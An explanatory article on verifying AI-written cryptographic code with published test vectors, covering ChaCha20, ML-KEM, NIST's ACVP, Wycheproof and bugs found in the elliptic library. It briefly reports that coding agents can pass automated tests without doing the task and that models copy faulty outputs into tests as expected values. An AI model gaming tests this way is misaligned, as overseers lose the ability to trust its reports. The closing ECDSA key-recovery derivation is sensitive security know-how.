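# Checking AI-written cryptographic code against independent test vectors

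## Why cryptographic code needs answers from outside

Cryptographic code keeps data secret, detects tampering or proves who sent a message. Web browsers, payment systems and encrypted disks depend on it, and most of it implements algorithms that standards bodies have published in full detail. Mistakes in the code are hard to spot because a wrong output looks much like a right one. Programmers therefore run the code on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with answers that somebody else has worked out. The *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government set up in 1995, tests code this way. Such tests matter more now that programmers use AI systems to write cryptographic code. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this AI-written code often contains exploitable flaws.

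### The algorithms and the tests

A *hash function* turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same message always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. A *cipher* uses the same secret key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back. With a *signature* algorithm, the owner of a pair of keys signs with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. A *key exchange* lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. ML-KEM, a key exchange, and ML-DSA, a signature algorithm, are recent NIST standards that should withstand quantum computers.

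Some of these algorithms draw random numbers as they run, but a tester can fix those numbers in advance so that each input has one correct output, which can be written down. A *test vector* is a fixed input together with its *expected value*, which is the output that correct code must give or, for an input that may be invalid, the correct verdict (accept or reject). A *known-answer test* runs the code on the vector's input and compares the result with the expected value.

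A *round-trip test* encrypts a message, decrypts the result with the same code and checks that the original comes back. Signing a message and then verifying the signature with the same code is also a round-trip test. These tests are popular because they need no expected value, so anybody can write one quickly without consulting a standard.

In testing, the *oracle* is whatever determines the right answer. It may be a stored value, a second program, a specification, or a server such as NIST's, which supplies inputs and checks the returned outputs but never receives the code. In a round-trip test, the only oracle is the *implementer's* own code, where the implementer is the person or AI system that wrote the code under test.

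### Why ordinary use does not reveal an error

A wrong ciphertext usually looks as random as a correct one, whereas a reader can spot a badly sorted list of names. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (RFC 8439; Nir and Langley, 2018) describes the output of the ChaCha20 cipher's central function as "64 random-looking bytes", and a slightly wrong version of the function will normally produce 64 random-looking bytes too. Good hashes and signatures also have no visible pattern that a fault would disrupt.

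A program can also keep working despite faulty cryptographic code. If the same faulty code runs at both ends, the sender's and receiver's mistakes cancel out and the message arrives intact. The exchange fails only when one end runs different, correct code. This happens within minutes of a web server going live, but it may not happen for years with software that reads only its own data, such as a backup tool or disk encryption.

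In 2014, a bug in the programming library libgcrypt affected some Linux users. The library contained a faulty version of a hash function called Whirlpool, which the disk-encryption tool cryptsetup could use to turn a user's passphrase into the key that unlocks the disk. The wrong hash was the same every time, so disks set up with it opened normally until libgcrypt's developers corrected the function. Meurer (2014), in *oldoldstable NEWS*, warned users of the Debian operating system that disks created with the broken hash would "fail to open from now on". According to cryptsetup's *FAQ*, anyone who already had the corrected library had to overwrite the name of the hash on the disk with "whirlpool_gcryptbug", which switches the broken version back on. The FAQ attributes the long delay in finding the bug to Whirlpool having almost no users.

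The case also shows that known-answer tests can miss a fault. The cryptsetup developer Broz (2014) explained in *Re: ANNOUNCE cryptsetup 1.6.4* that the fault appeared only when a program fed the message to the hash function in several chunks, as cryptsetup did. A test that passed in the whole message at once would have got the right answer. An expected value from outside is necessary, but the test also has to call the code the way real programs do.

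### One wrong rotation in ChaCha20

ChaCha20, which Daniel J. Bernstein designed, is simple enough to follow by hand. Its basic step, the *quarter round*, takes four numbers a, b, c and d. Each is 32 bits long, and programmers write it as eight hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f, each standing for four bits). The step uses three operations:

- addition, dropping any carry beyond 32 bits;
- exclusive or (XOR, written ^), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree;
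- left rotation (written <<<), which shifts the bits to the left and brings those that fall off the end back in on the right.

Nir and Langley publish a test vector for this step alone. Its inputs are a = 11111111, b = 01020304, c = 9b8d6f43 and d = 01234567. Working through the four lines of the quarter round gives:

| Line | Operations | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a += b; d ^= a; d <<<= 16 | a = 12131415, d = 51721330 |
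| 2 | c += d; b ^= c; b <<<= 12 | c = ecff8273, b = d8177edf |
| 3 | a += b; d ^= a; d <<<= 8 | a = ea2a92f4, d = 5881c4bb |
| 4 | c += d; b ^= c; b <<<= 7 | c = 4581472e, b = cb1cf8ce |

The final values, ea2a92f4, cb1cf8ce, 4581472e and 5881c4bb, are the four that Nir and Langley print.

An implementer could easily type 8 instead of 7 in the last line, since the line above ends in 8. Before that last rotation, b is 9d9639f1. Rotating it by 7 bits gives cb1cf8ce. Rotating it by 8 bits moves the first two hexadecimal digits to the end and gives 9639f19d. The other three outputs are still correct, because rotating b is the last step of the quarter round, and the wrong value of b looks no more suspicious than the correct one.

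The wrong b soon affects the whole block of output, because each quarter round works on the results of earlier ones. To make a block, ChaCha20 arranges the key, a block counter, a number used only once (the nonce) and some constants as sixteen 32-bit numbers, and runs 80 quarter rounds over them. It then adds the starting numbers back in and writes out the result as 64 bytes.

Yet the faulty cipher still decrypts its own messages. ChaCha20 does not encrypt by scrambling the message itself. It produces a stream of bytes, the *keystream*, and XORs it with the plaintext. To decrypt, it produces the same keystream again and XORs it with the ciphertext. Since XORing with the same number twice changes nothing, for a plaintext P and any keystream K,

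(P ^ K) ^ K = P.

In the published vector for the whole cipher, the plaintext begins with the word "Ladies". The letter L is 4c and the first keystream byte is 22, so the first byte of the published ciphertext is 4c ^ 22 = 6e. If the faulty code produces b7 instead of 22 (an invented value, but any other would do), the ciphertext begins with 4c ^ b7 = fb, and decryption gives fb ^ b7 = 4c, which is L again. The round-trip test passes, and it would pass for every message, key and nonce. It would pass even if the keystream were all zeros, which would make the ciphertext identical to the plaintext.

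The known-answer test fails. The quarter-round vector has cb1cf8ce where the code gives 9639f19d, and the other three numbers match, so the programmer has a good idea of where to look. A test of the whole cipher would also fail, but it would give much less indication of the cause.

Round-trip tests expose mistakes that encryption and decryption don't share, such as a decryption routine that drops the last few bytes of a long message. They can catch few mistakes in ChaCha20, because it uses the same code for both directions. Testing a key exchange program against a copy of itself has a similar weakness, because both copies can compute the same wrong secret. Hash functions can't be round-trip tested at all, because there is no way to recover the input from the output.

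### When an AI system writes both the code and the tests

Programmers have always been able to misread a standard and then write tests that repeat the misreading. RFC 8439 also defines Poly1305, which computes a short tag from a message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect tampering, and its pseudocode for Poly1305 could lead to this mistake. There, "key[0..15]" means the 16 bytes numbered 0 to 15. A few lines later, the same notation gives the first block of the message as bytes 0 to 16, which on the same reading is 17 bytes. In the prose, blocks are 16 bytes long. An implementer who followed the pseudocode could write code that takes 17 bytes, then work out the expected tags for the tests in the same way. The code would pass its tests, and two copies of the program would accept each other's tags. Nir and Langley state that the prose and test vectors prevail where the pseudocode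 disagrees with them. The correct tag for their 34-byte sample message begins a8 06 1d c1, however an implementer reads the pseudocode.

An AI system that writes code is often asked to write the tests too, in the same session and with its own code in view. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects fault detection. They had five language models solve programming tasks in Python and kept, for each task, the wrong solution that was hardest to catch. Then they asked the same model for tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the request followed the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when the model started afresh from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step with the code in view did not close the gap.

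Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, even though they did not consistently cover more of the code and often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests did. This suggests that a model that has seen the faulty code tends to write down the faulty answer as the expected value. Konstantinou and colleagues draw the same inference cautiously, because they did not check the expected values directly.

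For *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 Java methods with real bugs that had since been repaired, and ran each generated test against both the buggy and the repaired version. When the eleven models saw the repaired version, 0.46% of their tests required the buggy behaviour and 8.51% caught the bug. When they saw the buggy version, 3.84% required the buggy behaviour and 2.98% caught the bug. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same letters, but the buggy version failed to do so when Java stored them in different ways. A model shown that version wrote a test that required "abc" and "abc" to be different. More capable models may not solve the problem, since the models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from buggy code.

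Neither study looked at cryptography, and the models in them are not the strongest of 2026, so the percentages will not carry over. The mechanism probably does, and errors are harder to spot in cryptography, because a person reading the test about "abc" can see that it is wrong, but nobody can see that 9639f19d is wrong. If an AI system runs its faulty quarter round, copies the output into a test as the expected value and reports that all tests pass, the report is true, and the test will keep passing as long as the fault remains. Starting a fresh session for the tests helps somewhat, but even then the models in the Python study missed three faults in four, and a fresh session of the same model may well misread a standard the same way again. A published vector avoids this problem because its expected value existed before the model read or wrote anything.

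AI systems produce code faster than people can read it, so human review may not make up for weak tests, even though a careful reviewer with the RFC open might spot the 8 that should be a 7. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI tools were writing around 90% of its proposed code changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that oversight then depends on the automated tests alone, which coding agents can sometimes pass without doing the task.

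The company in that study did not see a rise in the share of changes that its developers later had to undo, which is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. This evidence is weaker for cryptographic code than for most code, because developers undo a change when somebody notices a fault, and a faulty cipher that decrypts its own messages appears to work.

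## How a known-answer test works, from input to verdict

A known-answer test is harder to run on ML-KEM than on ChaCha20, because ML-KEM draws random numbers and returns several values. ML-KEM is a *key-encapsulation mechanism*, a type of key exchange. Alice generates a public encapsulation key and a private decapsulation key. Bob runs the encapsulation function on her public key to get a 32-byte shared secret and a ciphertext. He sends her the ciphertext, and she uses her private key to recover the same secret from it. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) defines three sizes of the algorithm. The lengths below are for ML-KEM-768, which NIST recommends as the default.

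### One ML-KEM test, step by step

In normal use, key generation begins by drawing two random 32-byte strings, the seeds d and z. In a test, the tester supplies both. From d, the code computes a key pair for K-PKE, a simpler encryption scheme inside ML-KEM. The K-PKE public key becomes the encapsulation key, ek, without any change. The decapsulation key, dk, consists of four pieces joined end to end (‖ means "followed by"):

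dk = K-PKE private key ‖ ek ‖ H(ek) ‖ z

H is a hash function with a 32-byte output, so dk is 1,152 + 1,184 + 32 + 32 = 2,400 bytes long. The code returns ek and dk, and the test passes if all 3,584 bytes match the expected ones.

Encapsulation takes ek and a 32-byte message m, which Bob's program would normally draw at random. The code computes:

(K, r) = G(m ‖ H(ek))

c = Encrypt(ek, m, r)

G is a hash function with a 64-byte output. The first half, K, is the shared secret. The second half, r, supplies all the randomness for the encryption, so ek and m determine the ciphertext c. The test compares the 1,088 bytes of c and the 32 bytes of K with their expected values.

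Decapsulation takes dk and c and needs no random numbers. The code decrypts c to get a message m′, hashes m′ together with H(ek) to get K′ and r′, and then encrypts m′ again. If the result matches c, the code returns K′. Otherwise, the ciphertext was invalid, perhaps because somebody altered it in transit, and the code returns a hash of z and c instead. NIST calls this *implicit rejection*. The calling program gets 32 random-looking bytes and no error message, so a tester needs an expected value for altered ciphertexts too.

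### Why every returned byte has to match

It might seem enough to compare the shared secret, since that is what Alice and Bob want. But the code computes K before it encrypts anything, so K can be right when c is wrong. Suppose an implementer leaves out the *noise*, the small random errors that encryption adds to a set of equations to make them hard for an attacker to solve. K still matches its expected value. A round-trip test passes as well, because decryption works without the noise, and the second encryption leaves out the same noise and so reproduces the same ciphertext. The encapsulation vector exposes the fault only if the tester compares c. (NIST's decapsulation vectors would also expose it, because the faulty second encryption would not reproduce NIST's ciphertext.)

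Tests can also miss a similar mistake in key generation. The seed z appears only in the last 32 bytes of dk, so code that writes 32 zeros there passes any test that compares only ek. Alice and Bob would still agree on their secrets. But an attacker who knew that z was zero could compute the output for any altered ciphertext and so recognise when Alice's program had rejected one, which the standard requires implementations to keep secret.

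In *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors*, Frost (2026) ran NIST's public vectors through three libraries and counted a case as passed only if every returned field matched. He could not run the full key-generation comparison on Go's standard library, because its public functions return the private key as a 64-byte seed and the vectors give the full 2,400-byte key. He recorded the comparison of the encapsulation key (ek) separately and did not count it as a pass.

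### Supplying the random numbers

A tester can supply d, z and m only if the code accepts them as inputs. In the drafts of the standard, key generation and encapsulation drew their random bytes internally. *More details on a "derandomized" layer for the API* (Moody, 2024) announced the NIST post-quantum team's plan to split each operation in two. An outer function draws the random bytes, reports an error if that fails, and otherwise passes them to an inner function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. The final standard has this design, and NIST tests the inner functions.

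Bernstein, the designer of ChaCha20, objected in Moody's thread that such tests miss bugs in the outer function, such as drawing too few random bytes or passing the wrong piece of memory to the inner function. He preferred the method of SUPERCOP, a test system that intercepts the program's requests for random bytes, so that the tests run the whole operation as an application would. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic code for Go, welcomed the change. Without an agreed inner function, he wrote, test vectors have no common function to test, and programmers have little reason to share them. He gave the example of PuTTY, a remote-login program that used biased secret numbers for one type of signature. A shared vector would have made the bias obvious immediately.

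An agreed inner function makes it practical to share vectors, but those vectors don't test how the outer function chooses m. If the outer encapsulation function always passed 32 zero bytes as m, the code would still pass every NIST test of the inner function. Anyone could then compute the shared secret K, which depends only on m and the public key. An application that supplied its own m could make the same mistake, so NIST wants programmers to keep the inner functions away from applications except for testing. The Go source code (2025) puts encapsulation with supplied randomness in a separate package, mlkemtest, with a comment that restricts it to known-answer tests.

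### How NIST's server runs a test

NIST's validation programme, the CAVP, tests code through the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP), which Fussell (2024), in *ACVP Protocol*, sets out in detail. NIST runs the server. The implementer or a testing laboratory runs a client, which acts as the *harness*: the program that feeds vectors to the code under test and records the verdicts. The two exchange messages in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A session has four steps:

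1. The client registers what the code can do. For ML-KEM, it lists the operations, the sizes and whether the code accepts private keys as seeds or in full. The server generates tests only for what is on the list.
2. The client downloads a *prompt*, which contains the inputs but no expected values. If the server is still generating the tests, it replies with a number of seconds to wait.
3. The client runs the code on each input and uploads a *response*, with each output under the number of its test case.
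4. The server compares the outputs with the expected values, which it has kept, and returns a verdict for each case and for the whole set.

Celi (2026), in *ACVP ML-KEM JSON Specification*, defines the fields for ML-KEM:

| Operation | Inputs in the prompt | Outputs in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | d, z | ek, dk |
| Encapsulation | ek, m | c, K |
| Decapsulation | dk (or its seed), c | K |
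| Check of a public or private key | ek or dk | true or false |

A set passes only if every case in it passes. The server has separate verdicts for a wrong answer, a missing answer and an answer that did not arrive before the set expired, so a client crash is not mistaken for a cryptographic error. After a failure, the client must download and rerun the whole set, even if only one case was wrong. For debugging, it can also request the expected output of each failed case alongside the output it sent. For official validation, NIST uses each vector set only once, so stored answers from an earlier session cannot be reused.

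The number of test cases is small. Celi (2025), in *CAVP / CMVP Perspective on KEMs*, reported 25 key pairs, 25 encapsulations and 25 decapsulations for each size of ML-KEM. The hash functions inside ML-KEM must pass separate tests.

### Functional, validation and Monte Carlo tests

ACVP gives each group of test cases a type. A *functional test* runs a normal operation on a valid input, as in the key-generation and encapsulation tests above. For ciphers, some inputs are random, and NIST chose others to exercise particular parts of the cipher.

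In a *validation test*, the input may be invalid. The server may alter a ciphertext at random before decapsulation, change the hash stored inside dk, or put too large a number into ek. ML-KEM does its arithmetic modulo 3,329, so the numbers in ek should run from 0 to 3,328, but each is stored in 12 bits, which can hold values up to 4,095. To check a key, the code decodes the numbers, reduces them modulo 3,329, encodes them again and compares the result with the original. A stored 3,330 comes back as 1, so the key fails the check. Code that skipped the check would treat 3,330 as 1 and still pass every test with a valid key. The test with 3,330 is a *negative test*, one whose input the code must reject.

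Decapsulation tests also belong to this type, although the client returns a 32-byte secret for them instead of true or false. This can confuse implementers. Roy (2025), in *ACVP KAT JSON File Format for ML-KEM encapDecap mode*, asked why three groups of validation tests in NIST's sample file had no true-or-false field when the others did. Those three were probably the decapsulation groups for the three sizes of ML-KEM.

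A *Monte Carlo test* runs the code many times and uses each output as the next input. Celi and Hammett (2026), in *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification*, define one for AES, a widely used standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time. In the simplest mode of AES, with a 128-bit key, the test works as follows (PT is the plaintext and CT the ciphertext):

```
Key[0] = KEY
PT[0] = PT
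for i = 0 to 99
    output Key[i] and PT[0]
    for j = 0 to 999
        CT[j] = AES_encrypt(Key[i], PT[j])
        PT[j+1] = CT[j]
    output CT[999]
    Key[i+1] = Key[i] XOR CT[999]
    PT[0] = CT[999]
```

The inner loop encrypts a block 1,000 times, using each ciphertext as the next input. The outer loop then changes the key and starts again from the last ciphertext. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so the code XORs it with CT[998] followed by CT[999]. The test performs 100,000 encryptions but has only 100 ciphertexts to compare.

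The chain makes rare faults easier to detect, because one wrong ciphertext makes every later one wrong. If a fault affects one random block in 10,000, a test of 100 separate blocks has about a 1% chance of hitting it. The Monte Carlo test has about one chance in 22,000 of missing it, assuming the blocks in the chain behave like random ones. The first wrong output also narrows the fault down to a stretch of 1,000 encryptions. Celi and Hammett add that long runs can reveal memory leaks and other problems that a single encryption would not.

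The client has to run this loop itself, and a mistake in the loop can make a correct cipher fail. The pseudocode for Triple DES, an older cipher, has "PT[j+1] = CT[i]" where the AES version has CT[j]. This is almost certainly a typo. A client that followed it literally would encrypt the same block in nearly all of the inner loop's 10,000 steps.

Some ciphers also have a *counter test*, for modes in which the code encrypts a series of counter values. The server works out from the results which values the code used and checks that none repeats.

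### Sample files, certificates and validated modules

People who claim that their code "passes the NIST tests" may mean any of these:

| What they did | Who can do it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Ran NIST's public sample files | Anyone | Their own comparison with published answers |
| Used the Demo server | Anyone who asks NIST for access, free of charge | NIST's verdict on newly generated tests, but no certificate |
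| Used the Production server | Accredited laboratories, for a fee | An algorithm certificate on NIST's public list |
| Had a module validated under FIPS 140-3 | Vendors, through an accredited laboratory | A certificate for a complete cryptographic module |

The sample files are on GitHub, with the inputs and expected values side by side. They are the easiest way to start and need no account, but passing them proves nothing to anyone else. NIST's *CAVP Testing*, which offers similar files for parts of algorithms, describes them as a way to verify code "informally" and warns that using them does not replace validation.

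NIST's Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System (ACVTS) includes a Demo server, which has run since 2017, and a Production server, which has run since 2019. By February 2025, the two servers had sent out about three million vector sets, and NIST had issued 45 validations for ML-KEM key generation and 52 for encapsulation and decapsulation. An algorithm certificate names the vendor, the implementation and the environment in which it ran.

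FIPS 140-3 is the standard for cryptographic modules, which may be software libraries, devices or a mixture of the two. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography. A module needs algorithm certificates before it can be validated, but NIST warns that these alone do not meet the requirements. Celi lists self-testing as a further requirement. Before a module first uses ML-KEM, it must run known-answer tests of key generation, encapsulation and decapsulation, and the decapsulation test must cover both the normal case and implicit rejection. The module must also run a round-trip test on each key pair it generates or imports, which can catch a damaged key pair even though no expected value is known in advance.

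### Using a failed test to find a bug

A failed comparison proves that something is wrong, but it may give little idea of the cause. *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* (Valsorda, November 2025) describes three examples. Valsorda had written the signature algorithm ML-DSA in Go over four days, and three bugs made the tests fail. He gave each bug to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was running the Opus 4.1 model. The agent could read the code and run the tests.

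The first bug left Valsorda with no output to compare, because signing never finished. ML-DSA produces a candidate signature, checks it, and starts again if it fails the check. Every candidate seemed to fail. The cause was wrong values for two constants, 1 and −1. They were hard to spot because the code stored numbers in *Montgomery form*, which speeds up the arithmetic by multiplying every number by a fixed factor. With the usual factor of 2³², for instance, ML-DSA code stores 1 as 4,193,792. Valsorda had needed an hour or two to find the bug by guessing and printing intermediate values. Claude Code worked in much the same way and took less time.

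With the constants corrected, signing finished, but the signature had the wrong length and only its first four bytes matched the expected value. Both symptoms strongly suggested the cause: a value was 32 bits (four bytes) long instead of 32 bytes. Valsorda found this bug easier than the wrong constants, but Claude Code found it harder and tried some wrong explanations first. Valsorda guessed that the long, random-looking outputs of the failed tests did not suit the way the model handles text.

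In the last case, verification rejected every valid signature, and the test reported only "invalid signature". The signing code now matched its vectors, so the fault had to be in verification. A round-trip test could not have located the fault, because when code rejects its own signature, either signing or verification may be wrong. *ACVP ML-DSA* (Celi, 2026) likewise lists separate modes for key generation, signing and verification in NIST's tests.

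Valsorda told Claude Code that the signatures matched the vector and that an intermediate value, w1, differed between signing and verification. The agent found the cause within minutes. Signing and verification both need only the high-order part of certain numbers. For signing, Valsorda had written a function that extracted this part and encoded it. He then reused the function in verification, where the code had already extracted the high-order part, so the extraction happened twice. This is like counting the whole thousands in 7,423 to get 7, then counting the whole thousands in 7 to get 0. Claude Code wrote a small test to confirm its explanation and proposed a fix, which made the tests pass.

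Valsorda threw the fix away because he thought it mediocre. Instead, he changed the function to take the high-order parts as its input, which made the code clearer and saved a conversion. He was also dissatisfied with the repair for the short value, because it changed the length of a piece of memory but not the amount that the program set aside for it. He had already fixed the two signing bugs himself and had gone back to the old code to see whether the agent could find them. He only wanted the agent to locate the bug, and he argued that this did not require him to trust the model or review its code, since he would work out the repair himself.

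Three successes out of three are encouraging, but they come from one expert, who described the symptoms precisely and already knew the answer in two of the cases. He also disclosed that Anthropic had given him a few months of free access, without asking him to write about it. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.1, so the mistakes he saw may not be typical of current models.

Expected values for the steps inside the algorithm would probably have shortened the search for the wrong constants. C2SP's *ML-KEM Intermediate values* provides these for ML-KEM. An implementer, or an AI system helping one, can compare the results step by step and stop at the first that differs. The quarter-round vector allows the same kind of check for ChaCha20.

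## Test vectors aimed at known mistakes

Random inputs, which make up much of NIST's test sets, test whether code works in ordinary use. But an attacker may search for the one input in billions of billions that the code handles wrongly. The signature algorithm ECDSA shows why random tests can miss such an input.

ECDSA does arithmetic on the points of an *elliptic curve*. Adding two points gives a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. Everyone who uses a given curve starts from the same point, G. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Nobody knows a practical way to get d from Q. Multiplying G by a certain large prime, n, gives the *point at infinity*, which behaves like zero.

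A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. To verify it, the code does the following:

1. It checks that r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1.
2. It hashes the message and keeps as many of the leftmost bits as n has. The result is a number, e.
3. It computes the point R = (e/s)G + (r/s)Q, dividing modulo n.
4. It accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of R, modulo n, equals r.

Suppose an implementer leaves out step 1 and an attacker sends r = 0 and s = 0. Division by zero is undefined, but some code returns 0 for it. Both multipliers in step 3 are then 0, so R is the point at infinity. If the library stores that point with an x-coordinate of 0, step 4 compares 0 with 0 and accepts, so the attacker can forge a signature on any message without the private key.

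Random tests won't reveal the missing check. A correct signing function never outputs a zero, so no valid signature contains one. If the tester alters a valid signature at random, step 4 will almost certainly reject it whether or not the code performs step 1. To catch the mistake, someone has to anticipate it and write a test vector for it.

Wycheproof is a large collection of test vectors aimed at known mistakes. Google engineers Bleichenbacher and Duong announced it in *Project Wycheproof* (2016) with over 80 test cases, which had already exposed more than 40 security bugs. Some of the bugs let the engineers recover private keys from widely used cryptographic libraries. C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, now maintains Wycheproof and has extended it to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

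### Groups, flags and results

Each Wycheproof file is in JSON and covers one algorithm with particular settings. BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, includes a copy of the file for ECDSA with the curve secp224r1, where n is 224 bits long, and the hash function SHA-256. The file divides its 471 vectors into *test groups*. The vectors in a group share a public key, so the harness can load the key once per group. In files for other algorithms, the vectors in a group may share a key size or a nonce size, and the harness can skip groups the code does not support.

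Each vector has a number, a comment, the inputs, the expected result and one or more *flags*. A flag stands for a type of mistake. Notes at the top of the file explain each flag, often with the CVE numbers of libraries that made the mistake. (CVE is a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.) The ECDSA file has 17 flags, including these:

| Flag | What the vector contains | Mistake it can expose |
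|---|---|---|
| InvalidSignature | Special values such as r = 0 and s = 0 | No range check, which may allow forgery |
| RangeCheck | r or s with n or another value added or subtracted | An incomplete range check |
| BerEncodedSignature | The right r and s in a non-standard encoding | A decoder that is too lenient |
| Untruncatedhash | A signature made without shortening the hash | Code that skips the same step |
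| SpecialCaseHash | A message whose hash has, for example, a long run of zeros | Arithmetic that fails on unusual values |
| InvalidTypesInSignature | 0.25, "true" or an empty list in place of r or s | Careless conversion to whole numbers |

The last type accounts for 63 consecutive vectors. They matter because some programming languages silently convert "false" or an empty list to 0, and an attacker can then use the zero as described above.

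Each test vector's result is *valid*, *invalid* or *acceptable*. The code must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. It may accept an input marked acceptable, which has some weakness or uses an outdated format.

Four neighbouring vectors in the ECDSA file show how narrow a negative test can be. They contain the same r and s and differ only in how they encode the signature's length. Vector 6 is valid. It begins 30 3c, where 30 marks a sequence and 3c is its correct length, 60 bytes. The other three are invalid. Vectors 7 and 8 write the length as 81 3c and 82 00 3c, which are longer encodings of 60, and vector 9 writes it as 3d, or 61. If code accepts vector 7 but handles the other three correctly, the programmer knows which line of the decoder to look at.

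Vector 5 replaces s with n − s, and its result is valid. Both values satisfy the ECDSA equation, so every ECDSA signature has a second form that anybody can compute. The vectors test the standard algorithm, which accepts both forms, so an application that needs a single signature per message has to add its own rule.

A tester needs both valid and invalid vectors, because a signature verifier that always returns "false" passes every test with an invalid signature, and one that always returns "true" passes every test with a valid signature.

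The tester has to decide whether inputs marked "acceptable" should pass. BoringSSL's *Handle "acceptable" Wycheproof inputs unambiguously* treats them as invalid unless a programmer lists their flag as an exception. In Go's similar scheme, the programmer should state for every such flag whether the input ought to pass. A harness that ignores acceptable vectors is easier to write, but it won't detect a change that makes the code accept a weak format it used to reject.

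### One ECDSA vector, from input to verdict

Vector 296 in the same file has the flag SpecialCaseHash and the result valid. Its message is the nine-digit number 426479724, written as text. SHA-256 turns this into a hash that starts with four zero bytes:

`00000000690ed426ccf17803ebe2bd0884bcd58a1bb5e7477ead3645f356e7a9`

The wording of the message suggests that somebody hashed one number after another until a suitable hash came up.

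The hash is 256 bits long and n is 224 bits long, so step 2 drops the last 32 bits, which are the last eight hexadecimal digits:

`e = 00000000690ed426ccf17803ebe2bd0884bcd58a1bb5e7477ead3645`

With this e and the public key from the test group, the x-coordinate in step 4 equals r. Correct code returns "true" and passes.

A JavaScript library called elliptic returned "false". It converted the hash to a number before shortening it, and a number has no leading zeros, just as 007 becomes 7. It then calculated how many bits to drop from the length of the number, which was now 28 bytes instead of 32. The right calculation is 32 × 8 − 224 = 32. The library computed 28 × 8 − 224 = 0 and dropped nothing, so it used

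`e = 690ed426ccf17803ebe2bd0884bcd58a1bb5e7477ead3645f356e7a9`

This is a different number, so R was a different point and the library rejected a valid signature.

The calculation of how many bits to drop goes wrong when the hash starts with even one zero byte, since 31 × 8 − 224 is 24 instead of 32. About one hash in 256 starts with a zero byte, so a test with 25 random messages would miss the bug about nine times in ten. Trail of Bits, the security company that found the bug, estimated in *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) that it affects only one signature in 2³², or about four billion, which is the chance of four leading zero bytes. In the common combination of SHA-256 with a 256-bit curve, there are no bits to drop and the bug never appears, which may be why so few users noticed it.

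### What the vectors found in elliptic

The library matters because so much software relies on it. Trail of Bits counted over 10 million downloads a week and close to 3,000 projects that use it. An intern at the company was writing a guide to Wycheproof and chose elliptic as the worked example. In July 2024, the intern wrote a harness, ran the vectors and read the source code behind each failure to separate real bugs from false alarms. Five were real, and each received a CVE number:

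| CVE | Algorithm | What elliptic failed to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-42459 | EdDSA | Check the length of the signature | It accepted signatures with zeros added or removed |
| 2024-42460 | ECDSA | Check that r and s each start with a 0 bit | It accepted incorrect encodings |
| 2024-42461 | ECDSA | Reject a length that starts with a zero byte | It accepted incorrect encodings |
| 2024-48949 | EdDSA | Check that s is smaller than n | It accepted altered signatures |
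| 2024-48948 | ECDSA | Allow for leading zeros in the hash | It rejected some valid signatures |

EdDSA is another signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. A signature is a point R and a number s, and to verify it, the code multiplies a fixed point by s. Multiplying that point by n gives zero, so s + n gives the same result as s. Without the range check, anyone who sees a valid signature (R, s) can produce another one, (R, s + n). A random change to s would not have exposed the bug, because the verification equation would have failed anyway.

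Trail of Bits calls this forgery, although the attacker can only make a second signature for a message that already has one. This could matter in a payment network where some participants use elliptic and others use a stricter library, because they would disagree about which payments are valid. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-48949* (2024) rates the bug critical, at 9.1 out of 10. The advisory that CIRCL (2024) reproduces rates it low, with a possible impact on applications that rely on signatures being unique. The low rating seems more reasonable for most applications.

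Elliptic's maintainers fixed the EdDSA range check on the day they received the report. They did not answer three messages about the ECDSA bug, which became public in October 2024. At that point the bug seemed to be only a nuisance, since an attacker gains little when a library rejects a valid signature.

Daniel Bleichenbacher, one of the two engineers who had announced Wycheproof, independently found the same fault and reported it on GitHub as bleichenbacher-daniel (2024), in *Invalid signature generation and private key exposure*. At first he thought that attackers probably couldn't exploit it, but by February 2025 he had shown that it could reveal private keys, because elliptic also used the faulty function to create signatures.

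ECDSA signs a message using a secret number k. It sets r to the x-coordinate of kG and computes s = (e + rd)/k modulo n, where e is the message hash and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k can work out d from these values. The library calculates k from the private key and the hash, so the same message always gets the same signature. On the 521-bit curve that Bleichenbacher tested, this calculation starts with 66 bytes, or 528 bits, and the code should drop the last seven bits. If the first byte is zero, the code counts only 65 bytes, computes 65 × 8 − 521 = −1 and drops no bits. It then uses 128k + t instead of k, where t is the seven bits it should have dropped. As a result, about one signature in 256 was wrong.

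An attacker who has the correct signature (r, s) and the faulty signature (r′, s′) of the same message can write, modulo n:

sk = e + rd

s′(128k + t) = e + r′d

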